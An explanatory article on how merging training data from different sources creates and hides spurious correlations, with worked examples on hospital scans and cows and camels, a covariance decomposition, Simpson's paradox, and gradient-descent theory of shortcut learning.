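# Spurious correlations in pooled training data: how they arise and why pooling hides them

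## Environments, pooled data and the cow-and-camel example

The training data for a machine-learning model usually comes from more than one source. A set of chest X-rays may combine images from several hospitals, and a set of animal photographs may combine images from several hundred cameras. Developers normally merge the sources, shuffle the examples and train one model on all of them. A spurious correlation is, roughly, a link between some feature of the examples and the right answer that holds in the training data but not everywhere the model will be used. Merging sources can create such correlations, and it can also hide the differences between sources that would have revealed them.

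*Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) gives the standard illustration, a thought experiment about correctly labeled photographs of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand in green pasture and most of the camels in desert, because that is where people tend to photograph them. A neural network trained on these photographs fails on pictures of cows on a sandy beach, which any person would find easy. It had lowered its training error by classifying green landscapes as cows and beige landscapes as camels. Sara Beery and colleagues had already tested real photographs of cows on beaches in 2018.

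Suppose the photographs came from two countries. Each country is then an *environment*, meaning a source of data or a set of conditions under which people collected it. *WILDS* (Koh, Sagawa and colleagues, 2020), a benchmark of ten datasets for testing models under changed conditions, includes one dataset whose environments are 323 wildlife cameras, another with five hospitals and a third with 2,586 product reviewers. Developers create *pooled data* when they merge and shuffle data from different environments and drop or ignore the record of where each example came from.

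The shape of a cow is a *stable signal* because its relation to the label is the same in every environment. The grass behind the cow is a *spurious signal* because its relation to the label is absent, weaker or reversed in some environments. A spurious signal can be harmless, but it becomes a *shortcut* when a trained model relies on it.

Statisticians use "spurious" more narrowly, for a correlation between two things with no causal link. Machine-learning researchers usually don't use it this way. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, read 287 papers on the subject and found only 12 that relied on causality. The most common reason for calling a correlation spurious, given in 126 papers, was that it fails to carry over to new data. Other reasons were that it was irrelevant to the task, harmful, or not something a human would use. These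 definitions can classify the same correlation differently. Tides and the brightness of the night sky both follow the moon, so the correlation between them is spurious in the statistician's sense. But it is stable if judged by whether it holds across environments, and a forecaster could use one to predict the other reasonably well for years.

Bell and Wang also point out that no correlation holds in every conceivable dataset, and that researchers rarely say which datasets they have in mind. This seems right, since "spurious" only has a definite meaning relative to a range of environments. Grass is a spurious signal for cows if the range includes beaches, but it might be a good one for a farmer who only photographs fields.

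### Training on an average

Training a network gradually lowers its average error on the whole pool of pictures. The network starts with arbitrary internal settings and makes predictions for a batch of pictures. A scoring rule measures how wrong those predictions are, and the training procedure adjusts the settings slightly to reduce the score, then repeats the process with the next batch for many rounds. Every picture counts equally in the average, wherever it came from. Choosing the model with the lowest average error is called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM), or *pooled training* when applied to merged data.

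That average does not distinguish grass from the shape of a cow. If shape identifies every cow and grass only most of them, a rule based on shape has the lowest possible error. Whether pooled training learns that rule depends on two properties of a feature. *Predictivity* is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and *availability* is how easily a network can extract and use it. Grass is less predictive than shape, but it can fill half the frame with a single colour, which can make it more available.

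*Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, a survey by Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2024), gives the usual view that when a spurious feature and the label are strongly correlated, pooled training will favour the spurious feature if it is the easier one to learn. Arjovsky and colleagues think it often is easier. But they concede that driving the training error to zero on data from a great many environments can lead to a rule that makes no mistakes in any environment, if the network can represent such a rule.

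### What shuffling throws away

Machine learning theory usually assumes that training and test examples come from the same distribution, and developers shuffle their data partly to make this true. Arjovsky and colleagues take their example from MNIST, a set of 70,000 small images of handwritten digits that researchers have used to compare classifiers since the 1990s.

Yadav and Bottou (2019), in *Cold Case*, worked out how MNIST was put together. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had released a training set written by 2,000 Census Bureau employees and a test set written by 500 high-school students, whose digits were much harder to recognise. MNIST's makers wanted training and test sets that resembled each other, so they put the digits of 250 students into each and filled the rest with digits from the employees. Wagstaff (2025), in *Realistic Handwritten Multi-Digit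 Writer (MDW) Number Recognition Challenges*, counts 539 writers in the training set and 535 in the test set, with nobody in both. The two sets therefore have a similar mix of students and employees, about half and half.

This changed what the test measured. NIST's split trained a classifier on digits written by employees and tested it on digits written by students. That is an *out-of-distribution* test, because the test data came from a different mixture than the training data. MNIST offers an *in-distribution* test, where both come from the same mixture. That was a sensible choice for ranking classifiers, but an MNIST score doesn't show how well a classifier trained on one population would do on the other. MNIST also did not keep the record of who wrote which digit. Yadav and Bottou recovered it a quarter of a century later by matching the images one by one to the NIST originals.

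In his talk *Learning Representations using Causal Invariance*, Bottou (2020) said, "Nature does not shuffle the data. We do!" He also raised the puzzle of how data collected in the past can contain a correlation that people distrust because it did not always hold in the past. The evidence against the correlation is in the differences between batches of data, and shuffling erases those differences.

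In the numerical version of the cow example, 80% of the cow pictures from one country show green pasture, compared with 90% from the other. Pooling equal numbers from each gives 85%, the same figure as if every country had a rate of 85%. An analyst who kept the two sets separate could see that the link between cows and grass varies by country, which is a reason to doubt it. In the pooled data, the link looks as reliable as any other correlation of the same strength.

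The ordinary check on a model doesn't help either. Developers measure accuracy on examples held back from training, but they usually pick those examples at random from the same pool. Cows appear on grass as often in the held-out pictures as in the training pictures, so a rule that classifies animals by landscape scores about the same on both.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network on a toy task, telling stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new images with the same layout, but its accuracy fell to chance when shape and position were no longer linked. At least three rules would pass any test with the original layout: classifying by shape, by position, or by the number of white pixels, since the moons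 were smaller. The result depends partly on the type of network, because a convolutional network, which treats all positions in an image alike, could not have used position. Collecting more data of the same sort doesn't obviously help, and Geirhos and colleagues argue that even very large datasets contain plenty of shortcuts.

### Two ways for a signal to vanish

People often describe a spurious signal as one that vanishes across environments, but this can mean two different things.

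Suppose the pictures came from two photo agencies instead of two countries. One agency supplies mainly cows and stamps its logo in the corner of every picture. The other supplies mainly camels and stamps nothing. In the pooled data, the logo is a good predictor of a cow. Within either agency's pictures, it doesn't help distinguish cows from camels, because every picture from the first agency has the logo and none from the second does. The *within-environment correlation*, the relation between feature and label among examples from a single environment, is therefore zero in both. Pooling creates a *between-environment correlation*, which exists only because the agencies differ both in how often the logo appears and in how often a cow does. Combined hospital data often contain correlations of this kind, where a mark that identifies the hospital predicts illness because hospitals have different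 shares of sick patients.

Grass, by contrast, predicts cows within each country, at 80% in one and 90% in the other, but fails as a predictor in a new environment, the beach. Merging the data didn't create this correlation, but it did hide the variation in its strength. Bottou's own example has the same structure. In collections of still photographs, a person near a phone is usually making a call, because people rarely photograph somebody standing idly beside one. Film footage has the same bias but also includes the frames just before and after the call, so the correlation is weaker but still present.

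An analyst can remove the logo signal completely by training on one agency's pictures alone, but training on one country's pictures alone leaves cows correlated with grass. The only sign in the training data that grass is an unreliable cue is the gap between 80% in one country and 90% in the other. If both countries had been at 90%, there would have been no sign of the problem until the model had to classify a cow photographed somewhere else.

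Definitions in the literature tend not to distinguish between two kinds of spurious correlation. Ye and colleagues, for instance, define a spurious attribute as one that is associated with the label in the training set but is "non-predictive" of it. That could mean that the attribute predicts nothing within any one source, or that it stops predicting when the source changes. Real signals can also be a mixture, with some correlation within each source and more added by pooling.

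### Environments and groups

An environment is where data came from. In this field, a *group* usually means a combination of a label and a spurious feature. The cow-and-camel collection has four groups: cows on grass, cows on sand, camels on grass and camels on sand. Cows on grass and camels on sand are called the *majority groups* because they fit the spurious correlation, and the two that don't are called the *minority groups*. One country's photographs will normally include all four groups, and cows on sand can come from either country.

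A model can have high average accuracy and still do badly on one group. *Worst-group accuracy* is accuracy on the group the model handles worst. In *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*, Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) placed photographs of birds on backgrounds of land or water, so that most waterbirds in the training set had water behind them. Only 56 of the 4,795 training pictures showed a waterbird on land. A model trained on the pooled data had 97.3% average accuracy on the test set but 60.0% on the worst group.

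Some papers keep the two ideas separate. *Generative Classifiers Avoid Shortcut Solutions* (2025) distinguishes the problem of rare groups, such as blond men in celebrity photographs, from the problem of a new source, such as tissue slides from a fourth hospital when the training slides came from three others. Many others blur them. Koh and colleagues use "domain" for hospitals and cameras but also for demographic groups in online comments. Creager, Jacobsen and Zemel (2020), in *Environment Inference for Invariant Learning*, say in a footnote that they use "domains", "environments" and "groups" interchangeably. They then use an algorithm to sort the bird pictures into two "environments", one mostly of birds on their usual background and the other mostly of birds on the wrong one. This is reasonable for their purpose, which is to help training methods that need environments when no record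 of sources exists. But nobody collected the photographs that way, and the two sets are really the majority and minority groups.

The term "group" has no settled definition. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) note in *Change is Hard* that researchers split data by label, by an attribute such as a patient's demographic group, or by both, and that these choices lead to very different problems. Groups can also overlap with environments. When a model might exploit the source of the data, such as the hospital, it makes sense to define groups by both label and source, so that one group might be the healthy patients of a particular hospital.

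"Group" and "environment" are not synonyms, though, because a group fixes the label. Every picture in the group "cows on sand" shows a cow, so no feature can correlate with the label within that group. An environment normally contains both cows and camels, so we can ask whether a signal predicts the label there, and the answer distinguishes the logo from the grass.

How the data is split into environments matters. Arjovsky and colleagues warn that two random halves of a dataset follow the same distribution, so comparing them reveals nothing, while splitting on an arbitrary variable can introduce new spurious correlations and destroy the stable relation the split was meant to find. A hospital code or camera number is often a better place to start. It has usually been recorded already, but it is lost if someone leaves it out when merging the files.

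## Probability: how mixing environments creates a correlation

The photo agency's logo and the grass behind the cow mislead a model for different reasons. A formula from probability theory distinguishes these reasons by splitting the correlation in pooled data into a part that exists within the environments and a part that comes only from differences between them.

The formula is about *covariance*, a measure of how far two quantities go together. Let S be a signal and Y the label, each equal to 1 when present and 0 when absent. Their covariance is the share of examples that have both, minus the share that would have both by chance, which is the share with S multiplied by the share with Y. For yes/no quantities, a covariance of zero means that neither helps to predict the other. (The familiar correlation coefficient is the covariance rescaled to lie between −1 and 1.) The formula is:

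Cov(S, Y) = E[Cov(S, Y | E)] + Cov(E[S | E], E[Y | E])

The letter E has two meanings here. Before a square bracket it means "the average of", and after a vertical bar it stands for the environment, so E[S | E] is the average of the signal within one environment.

The first term, the within-environment part, is the average of the covariances within each environment, weighted by each environment's share of the data. The second term, the between-environment part, uses only two numbers from each environment, such as the share of a hospital's scans that carry a mark and the share that show disease. It is the covariance of those two numbers across environments.

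Within any environment, the average of S times Y equals the covariance of S and Y plus the product of their averages. Averaging this over the environments and subtracting the product of the overall averages gives the pooled covariance, which therefore equals the average covariance within environments plus the covariance, across environments, between the average of S and the average of Y.

With only two environments, which supply shares p and 1 − p of the data, the second term is p(1 − p) times the difference in the average signal times the difference in the average label. It is therefore zero if the environments have the same average signal or the same average label. For given differences, it is largest in magnitude when the two environments supply equal amounts of data.

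### Two hospitals and a scanner mark

Suppose two hypothetical hospitals each contribute 1,000 scans. Hospital A treats many seriously ill patients, and 30% of its scans show the disease, compared with 5% at Hospital B. Hospital A's scanner prints a small mark on 90% of its scans, and Hospital B's scanner prints the same mark on 10%. Within each hospital, the mark is independent of the disease.

| | Hospital A | Hospital B | Pool |
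|---|---|---|---|
| Marked, diseased | 270 | 5 | 275 |
| Marked, healthy | 630 | 95 | 725 |
| Unmarked, diseased | 30 | 45 | 75 |
| Unmarked, healthy | 70 | 855 | 925 |
| Disease rate among marked scans | 30% | 5% | 27.5% |
| Disease rate among unmarked scans | 30% | 5% | 7.5% |

A doctor at either hospital would learn nothing about disease from the mark. In the pooled data, however, a marked scan is almost four times as likely to show disease as an unmarked one, because 900 of the 1,000 marked scans come from Hospital A, where disease is six times as common.

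In the pool, 13.75% of scans are both marked and diseased. Half of all scans have the mark and 17.5% show disease, so if the two were independent, 8.75% of scans would have both. The covariance is the difference, 0.05. The within-environment part is zero because the covariance is zero in each hospital, and the between-environment part is ½ × ½ × 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.05. The whole correlation therefore comes from the differences between the hospitals.

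In 1903 Yule warned of "the fallacies that may be caused by the mixing of distinct records" in *Notes on the Theory of Association of Attributes in Statistics*. His example was an attribute that is not inherited and that 50% of fathers and sons have, but only 10% of mothers and daughters. If a researcher mixes the father–son and mother–daughter records in equal numbers, 43⅓% of the children of parents with the attribute have it themselves, against 30% of children in general. Yule called this a "large but illusory inheritance". It appears because parents with the attribute are mostly fathers, whose children in these records are sons, and sons have the attribute more often than daughters.

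Yule also gave a general formula for the size of the illusory association, which is the between-environment term in older notation, and drew a practical rule from it. If doctors give an antitoxin mostly to men, and men recover more often anyway, the antitoxin will appear to work even if it has no effect. Doctors can prevent this by treating the same proportion of each sex. Similarly, if both hospitals' scanners marked the same share of images, the between-environment term would be zero however much the disease rates differed.

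### Why more pooled data does not help

Now take a single hospital with 2,000 scans. Its staff use a portable scanner for patients too ill to leave their beds, and only the portable scanner prints the mark. Of the 1,000 marked scans, 275 show disease, compared with 75 of the 1,000 unmarked scans. Here the link between mark and disease exists among patients of the same hospital, so all of the covariance is within the environment.

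The table for this hospital is identical to the pooled table above, so an analyst who has only the marks and the diagnoses cannot tell which of the two situations produced it. Collecting more pooled data doesn't help, because a larger sample only gives a more precise estimate of the same four percentages. Many intermediate cases would give the same table, such as one with 0.02 of the covariance within hospitals and 0.03 between them. The pooled data determine only the sum of the two parts. With the hospital codes, the analyst could distinguish these cases by making one table per hospital.

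A scan contains much more than a mark and a diagnosis. Differences in sharpness or in how patients are positioned could reveal which hospital a scan came from, and an algorithm might use them to separate the pooled scans by hospital. This can work, but only with an assumption about which differences reflect the hospital and which reflect the illness. Lin, Tan and colleagues (2022) proved in *ZIN* that some such assumption is unavoidable, using an argument that starts from the averaging of correlations.

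### Averaging and cancellation

The first term of the formula is an average, so it hides the difference between the two countries. Suppose cows and camels are equally common in both, and grass is behind 80% of cows and 20% of camels in the first country, and 90% of cows and 10% of camels in the second. The covariance between grass and cows is then 0.15 in the first country, 0.20 in the second and 0.175 in the pool. The between-environment term is zero because both countries have the same share of cows.

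Lin and colleagues show that the loss can be worse than this. They describe two processes that could have generated the data, which has two yes/no features and a label. Each process has two environments of equal size. The table gives the percentage of examples in which each feature agrees with the label.

| | First feature | Second feature |
|---|---|---|
| Process 1, by environment | 75% and 75% | 80% and 90% |
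| Process 2, by environment | 80% and 70% | 85% and 85% |
| Pool, under either process | 75% | 85% |

The first feature is stable under process 1, and the second is stable under process 2. In both processes the two features' errors are independent of each other, so the full pooled tables also match. For example, both features agree with the label in 63.75% of examples under either process. The rule with the lowest error on the pool is to follow the second feature, which is right 85% of the time. This rule is stable under process 2 but is a shortcut under process 1. The pooled data give no evidence for one process over the other, but anyone who had the two environments separately could see which column was constant.

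Lin and colleagues then prove a general version. For any pooled distribution of this kind in which the spurious features are related to the label, another process with different stable features generates the same distribution. This applies to whole images as well as to pairs of yes/no features. Methods that try to recover environments from pooled data can still work when their extra assumptions are true, for example that a model trained on the pool will rely mainly on the spurious feature. When Lin and colleagues tested methods without environment labels on coloured digits, each one failed on at least one of two versions of the data. They propose using additional information, such as the time or place of each observation, which is often easy to keep.

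*Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?* (2023), a paper on graph data such as molecules, gives a harder case. The stable part of each graph disagrees with the label 20% of the time in both environments, while the spurious part disagrees 10% of the time in one and 30% in the other. After mixing, both parts disagree 20% of the time, so the two signals are equally strong. Two existing methods for inferring the environments failed on data like this and did worse than ordinary pooled training.

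Pooling can also cancel correlations. Suppose 20% of scans show disease at each of two equally large hospitals. At one hospital, a mark appears on 60% of diseased scans and 40% of healthy ones. At the other, it appears on 40% of diseased scans and 60% of healthy ones. The covariances between the mark and disease are 0.032 and −0.032, respectively. In the pool, half of the diseased scans and half of the healthy scans have the mark, so the covariance is zero.

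This helps a simple model, because the mark alone no longer lowers the error. But if the first hospital sends twice as many scans as the second, a positive correlation returns. A flexible network might also identify the hospital from other details of the image, and could then use the mark in opposite ways for the two hospitals.

Yule's example contains a different kind of cancellation, between two correlations that are both created by pooling. Mixing father–daughter with mother–son records produces what he called "disinheritance", because the parents with the attribute are mostly fathers, and their children in these records are daughters. The covariance is −0.04, compared with +0.04 for the same-sex records. Pooling all four kinds of record in equal numbers gives a covariance of zero, which is the correct value in this example.

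### Simpson's paradox

Effects of this kind are best known as Simpson's paradox, after a 1951 paper by the statistician Edward Simpson. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Simpson's Paradox* (2021) defines it broadly, as an association that emerges, disappears or reverses when a population is divided into subpopulations. The two-hospital example is a special case, where the association exists in the whole population but not in any subpopulation. The encyclopedia calls this "Yule's Association Paradox" and says it is typical of two variables with a common cause. For example, heavy drinking can lead people both to sleep in their clothes and to wake up with a headache, so the two are associated overall, but not among people who drank the same amount the night before.

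Simpson's own example involved 52 patients. Half of the treated patients recovered and so did half of the untreated, so the treatment seemed useless. But among men the recovery rate was about 61% with treatment and 57% without, and among women it was about 44% with treatment and 40% without.

In the covariance formula, the average covariance within the sexes is about +0.0075, and the covariance between them is about −0.0075. The second part is negative because women were more likely to get the treatment and less likely to recover. The two parts cancel. If the negative part had been slightly larger in magnitude, the pooled data would have suggested that the treatment did harm. Such reversals happen in real data. Early in the Covid-19 pandemic, a larger share of known cases died in Italy than in China, although within every age group the share was larger in China.

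The formula covers the hospital example and all others of its kind. The pooled association is the sum of a within-environment part and a between-environment part, which can have any combination of signs. A reversal is impossible when the between-environment part is zero, which is the reason for Yule's rule about treating the same proportion in each environment.

The encyclopedia cites simulations in which at most about 3% of randomly generated tables showed this kind of mismatch. That figure is probably not a good guide to merged training data, because hospitals differ systematically in both their patients and their equipment, and a difference in both is enough to make the between-environment term nonzero. The figure also leaves out cases in which pooling strengthens or weakens a correlation without changing its sign, and these can mislead a model too.

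For grass, the combined table and the separate tables all show a relation in the same direction, and only its strength differs. The usual puzzle in Simpson's paradox, whether to believe the combined table or the separate ones, therefore doesn't arise.

### A regression with a cause and an effect

Arjovsky and colleagues give a small example in which the changing strength of a correlation is easy to calculate. X1 is random with variance (a measure of spread) s. Y equals X1 plus independent noise, also with variance s. X2 equals Y plus independent noise with variance 1. All three variables have mean zero. X1 causes Y, and Y causes X2. There are two environments, one with s = 10 and the other with s = 20, and the task is to predict Y from X1 and X2.

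The relation between X1 and Y is the same everywhere, since Y is always X1 plus noise. But X2 predicts Y better in both environments, because it differs from Y by noise of variance 1, whereas X1 differs by noise of variance 10 or 20.

Call the noise in Y "U" and the noise in X2 "V". Then Y = X1 + U, and X2 − X1 = U + V. A forecaster who already knows X1 only has to estimate U, and the difference X2 − X1 is a blurred measurement of it. The best linear estimate multiplies that measurement by the share of its variance that comes from U, which is s/(1 + s). The prediction is therefore:

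X1 + [s/(1 + s)] × (X2 − X1) = [1/(1 + s)] × X1 + [s/(1 + s)] × X2

Arjovsky and colleagues write these weights using σ, which normally denotes a standard deviation, but the formulas are correct only if σ is the variance.

| | Weight on the cause, X1 | Weight on the effect, X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Environment with s = 10 | 0.091 | 0.909 |
| Environment with s = 20 | 0.048 | 0.952 |
| Equal pool of both | 0.0625 | 0.9375 |
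| X1 used alone, either environment | 1 | – |

Pooling equal amounts of data gives noise with an average variance of 15, so the pooled weights are 1/16 and 15/16. Every environment average is zero in this example, so the between-environment term is also zero. The link between X2 and Y has the same structure as the one in the grass example. Analyzing the environments separately would show that the weights in the first two rows differ, while X1 used alone has a weight of exactly 1 in both. The difference between the rows is small and might be hard to detect with few examples.

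The pooled rule has an average squared error of about 0.94 on data like the training data, compared with 15 for a rule that uses X1 alone.

Suppose someone changes X2 from outside without touching Y. Arjovsky and colleagues imagine setting it to a million. The pooled rule then predicts about 937,500 for Y, although Y is still near zero. Even if X2 is only held at zero, its usual average, the pooled rule has a squared error of about 28, nearly twice that of the rule based on X1. The pooled rule can also fail when nobody interferes with X2. In an environment where s is only 0.1, predicting Y from its cause, X1, gives a squared error of 0.1, but the pooled rule still puts most of its weight on X2 and has an error of about 0.88.

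Giving the environments different weights in the average doesn't solve the problem. Any mixture of the two has an average noise variance between 10 and 20, so the weight on X2 stays between 0.909 and 0.952. Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under mild conditions, training for the worst environment instead of the average leads to a solution that some weighted average of the environments' errors would also give. That solution therefore also puts a large weight on X2.

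*Environment Invariant Linear Least Squares* (Fan, Fang and colleagues, 2023) studies linear prediction when an unknown set of variables has the same relation to the outcome in every environment. The paper proves that data from one environment cannot identify that set. For any rule that also uses other variables, some distribution satisfies all the assumptions and makes that rule the best predictor. Merged data without source labels have the same limitation. With the labels, two environments can be enough if they differ in the right way.

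Zhang, Shen and Zhang (2026), in *Bayesian Environment Invariant Regression*, study what happens when an analyst ignores the environments and chooses predictors with a standard Bayesian method. The method starts with a probability that each predictor is irrelevant, then uses the data to update the probabilities of different sets of predictors. They prove that, as the pooled data grow, the probability of the correct set becomes negligible relative to that of the full set, which includes the spurious predictors.

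The proof assumes that the data follow a linear model with normally distributed noise, that every environment supplies a non-negligible share of the examples, and that no predictor is nearly a combination of the others. It also places technical limits on the prior and on the size of the effects. The most important condition is that each predictor's spurious effects do not cancel when averaged over the environments with suitable weights. The average must stay above a threshold that shrinks as the dataset grows, becoming about eight times smaller between 10,000 and a million examples. Cancellation would therefore have to be nearly exact to protect a large dataset, which seems unlikely to happen by accident.

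The theorem also covers only some spurious correlations. Zhang and colleagues define a spurious predictor as one that depends on the outcome within at least one environment, and they centre the data, which removes differences in the averages. Their result therefore applies to signals like grass or X2, but not to the scanner mark, which has no relation to disease within either hospital.

In their simulations, they compared the pooled method with their own, which keeps the environments separate, and added environments one at a time. The second environment was a copy of the first, and the third reversed all the spurious effects. Their method found the correct predictors more often with three environments of 25 examples each than with two identical environments of 50 each, despite having less data. The pooled method improved little with any of the additions. The comparison favours their method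 because the data came from exactly the model it assumes. But in a second set of simulations, which relaxed that model, pooled methods again improved only slightly when the number of examples per environment rose from 50 to 200.

### When the signal is worth keeping

Using a spurious signal is not always a mistake, because the signal lowers the error while the mixture stays the same. In the two-hospital pool, the best prediction without the mark is a 17.5% chance of disease for every scan, which gives an average squared error of 0.144. With the mark, the predictions are 27.5% and 7.5%, and the error falls to 0.134. This improvement will last as long as the same two hospitals send scans in the same proportions.

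A third hospital marks half of its scans at random and has a disease rate of 10%. Using the mark there raises the model's error from 0.096 to 0.106, which is as much as it lowered the error on the pooled data. Whether the model should use the mark therefore depends on where it will be used.

Zuo and Wang (2026), in *Environment-Adaptive Covariate Selection*, try to make this choice systematically. Earlier research found that models restricted to causal or stable predictors often do no better than models trained on pooled data in the ordinary way, even on data from quite different environments. Zuo and Wang argue that this happens because researchers seldom observe all the causes of an outcome, so a predictor that isn't a cause can serve as a *proxy* for a cause missing from the data. The scanner mark is a proxy for the hospital, and so for whatever makes one hospital's patients sicker than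 another's.

In the paper's main example, the outcome Y is the sum of two causes, C1 and C2, and some noise. C1 is unobserved. A proxy, X, equals C1 minus C2 plus its own noise. The causes and noise terms are independent, and each has variance 1. Predicting Y from C2 alone gives a squared error of 2, and adding X reduces it to 1.5.

Zuo and Wang derive the exact condition under which the proxy becomes harmful. With the numbers above and no change in the average of C1, this happens when the variance of the noise in X rises from 1 to more than 3. Extra noise in C2 does not affect whether the proxy is worth keeping. A shift in the average of C1 makes the proxy more valuable, because X then reflects a change that C2 does not.

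Their method fits one model on the pooled data for each candidate set of predictors. It then uses the separate training environments to learn which set works best given features of an environment that can be computed without labels, such as how much X varies and how strongly it correlates with C2. In a new environment, it computes the same features from a batch of unlabelled examples and picks a model. The models can be fitted on pooled data, but learning to choose between them requires a record of which environment each example came from. The proxy must also fail in some of those environments, or the method can't learn when to drop it.

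The gains on real data are modest. Zuo and Wang predicted hourly bicycle rentals in Washington, D.C., from the weather, treating each of 730 days as an environment. Their method had an average squared error of 33.8, compared with 35.1 for ordinary regression on the pooled data. A method that uses only predictors with a stable relation to the outcome found none, so it predicted the average and had an error of 47.4. This supports the view that requiring stability can hurt predictions more than it helps. The best result, 30.4, came from a more flexible model that adjusted every weight to the day. On census data from 51 environments (the US states and Puerto Rico), the improvement in predicting income was smaller than the variation between test runs.

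Methods of this type also cannot distinguish extra noise in the hidden cause C1 from extra noise in the proxy X, because both have the same effect on everything a forecaster can observe without labels. The difference matters because extra noise in C1 makes X more informative about Y and worth keeping, while enough extra noise in X means it should be dropped. Similarly, a new hospital that marks 90% of its scans may have patients as sick as Hospital A's, or it may just have a similar scanner, and its unlabelled marks would look the same either way. Zuo and Wang say such cases call for outside knowledge, for example about which changes are likely to occur.

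## Theory of training: how gradient descent takes up a spurious signal from the pool

In the regression example above, the pooled rule put most of its weight on X2 because X2 followed Y more closely than the stable predictor did. That explanation doesn't work for the cow example, because shape alone identifies every cow. *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) examines why models trained on pooled data use the background anyway.

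Earlier theorists mostly argued that models use a spurious feature either because the stable feature is noisy, so the spurious one adds information, or because the spurious feature is simpler to compute. Nagarajan and colleagues designed a task in which neither condition holds.

### A task that should be easy

Each example in the task consists of two numbers, a stable feature and a spurious feature. The stable feature equals the label y, which is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The spurious feature equals yB with probability p and −yB otherwise, where B is the strength of the feature (for example, how vivid the background is). The classifier multiplies each number by a weight, adds the results to get a score, and predicts "cow" if the score is positive.

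An example's *margin* is its score multiplied by its label. It is positive when the classifier is right, and larger when the classifier is more confident. If a straight boundary can separate the two classes, gradient descent with the usual scoring rule slowly approaches the *max-margin* classifier. Among classifiers that give every training example a margin of at least 1, this one has the smallest norm, meaning the square root of the sum of its squared weights.

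In the easy task, the max-margin classifier ignores the background. Majority examples have a margin of w₁ + Bw₂ and minority examples have a margin of w₁ − Bw₂, where w₁ is the stable weight and w₂ the spurious one. Any nonzero w₂ lowers one group's margin, so w₁ must exceed 1 to keep that margin at 1. The smallest-norm solution that gives every example a margin of at least 1 is therefore w₁ = 1 and w₂ = 0. This holds for any p below 1, so even if 99% of cows stand on grass, a single cow on sand is enough to rule out a nonzero w₂.

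But when Nagarajan and colleagues built a similar task from real images, the max-margin classifier did use the background. They sorted handwritten digits into 0–4 and 5–9 and added a two-valued "background" that agreed with the label more often than not. When they tested the classifier on digits whose background always disagreed with the label, accuracy fell steadily as the correlation in the training data rose. The four-point version leaves out how long training takes and how much examples vary, and both matter.

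### The first step

In this example, training starts with both weights at zero, where every example has the same loss. Gradient descent then moves each weight in proportion to the pooled average of the feature times the label. This average is 1 for the stable feature and pB − (1 − p)B = (2p − 1)B for the spurious feature. Nagarajan and colleagues identify this step as the point where the classifier absorbs the spurious correlation.

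After the step, the margin of a minority example is proportional to

1 − (2p − 1)B²

The classifier therefore gets the minority wrong if (2p − 1)B² is greater than 1. With p = 0.9, this happens when B is above 1.12, so a slightly stronger background that is right only 90% of the time can outweigh a shape that is always right. B is squared because a stronger feature gets a larger weight and also adds more to the score per unit of weight.

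Fazla and Hashemi (2026), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing*, prove a result of the same form for neural networks in the *neural tangent kernel* regime, where the network is so wide that its output changes almost linearly with its weights during training. The spurious feature has strength βˢ, the core (stable) feature has strength βᶜ, and a share α of the examples belongs to the majority. If βˢ(2α − 1) is greater than βᶜ, there is an initial period of training in which the expected margin is positive for every majority example and negative for every minority example. The theorem doesn't specify the length of this period.

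When the two labels are equally common in the pool, the first push on a feature's weight equals the pooled covariance between the feature and the label, which is the quantity in the covariance formula. A scanner mark with a given pooled covariance therefore gets the same push whether it predicts disease within hospitals or only through the differences between them.

Opposite correlations can also hide each other. Suppose one environment has p = 0.9 and another of equal size has p = 0.3, with B = 1 in both. The first pushes the spurious weight by 0.8 and the second by −0.4, so the pool pushes it by 0.2. Two environments that both had p = 0.6 would give the same push. Merging does help here, since the minority now goes wrong only if B exceeds 2.24. But the clearest sign that the feature is unreliable, a push that changes direction between environments, has disappeared. (Some training methods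 that keep environment labels look for exactly this kind of disagreement.)

### Statistical skew

The early mistakes do not last in the easy task. Once the majority examples have large margins, their loss is small and they contribute little to the gradient. The minority examples then have enough influence to stop the spurious weight from growing, while the stable weight keeps increasing. Since decisions depend only on the ratio of the two weights, the classifier moves towards the max-margin solution.

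It does this extremely slowly. Nagarajan and colleagues solved the case B = 1 exactly, for training in very small steps with an exponential scoring rule, which behaves much like the usual one. After training time t (the number of steps times the step size), the weights satisfy:

w₁ + w₂ = ln(1 + 2pt)

w₁ − w₂ = ln(1 + 2(1 − p)t)

The spurious weight levels off at ½ ln(p/(1 − p)), which is 1.1 for p = 0.9. The stable weight grows without limit, but only logarithmically in t. The table gives the spurious weight as a fraction of the stable weight, calculated from these formulas.

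| Training time | p = 0.6 | p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.70 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.26 |
| 10,000 | 0.02 | 0.13 |
| 100,000,000 | 0.01 | 0.06 |

The fraction shrinks like 1/ln t, and ln t² = 2 ln t, so halving it requires roughly squaring the training time. Nagarajan and colleagues prove the same rate for every easy task in which the majority and minority have the same distribution of stable features. They show that the fraction lies between two bounds that shrink like 1/ln t, increase with p, and are zero when p = 0.5.

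With B = 1, the classifier gets all four groups right throughout training, but the leftover spurious weight can still cause errors in a new environment where the spurious feature is stronger. At t = 100 and p = 0.9, a misleading background about four times as strong as any in the training data would reverse the prediction.

Nagarajan and colleagues call the imbalance in group sizes a *statistical skew*. To isolate its effect in neural networks, they took 30,000 digit images and made two copies of each, one with an extra channel that agreed with the label and one with an extra channel that disagreed. These 60,000 images formed a control set with no correlation between the channel and the label. For the comparison set, they duplicated the majority images until the majority outnumbered the minority by 10 to 1, giving 330,000 images. Duplicates add no new points, so the max-margin classifier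 is the same for both sets, and any difference between the trained networks must come from the imbalance.

The network trained with the duplicates lost more accuracy when the researchers changed the strength of the extra channel or reversed its relation to the label. A second experiment gave the same result with coloured lines added to 5,000 photographs, although even the control network in that experiment was not fully robust to changes in the lines. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that another cause, specific to neural networks, also contributed.

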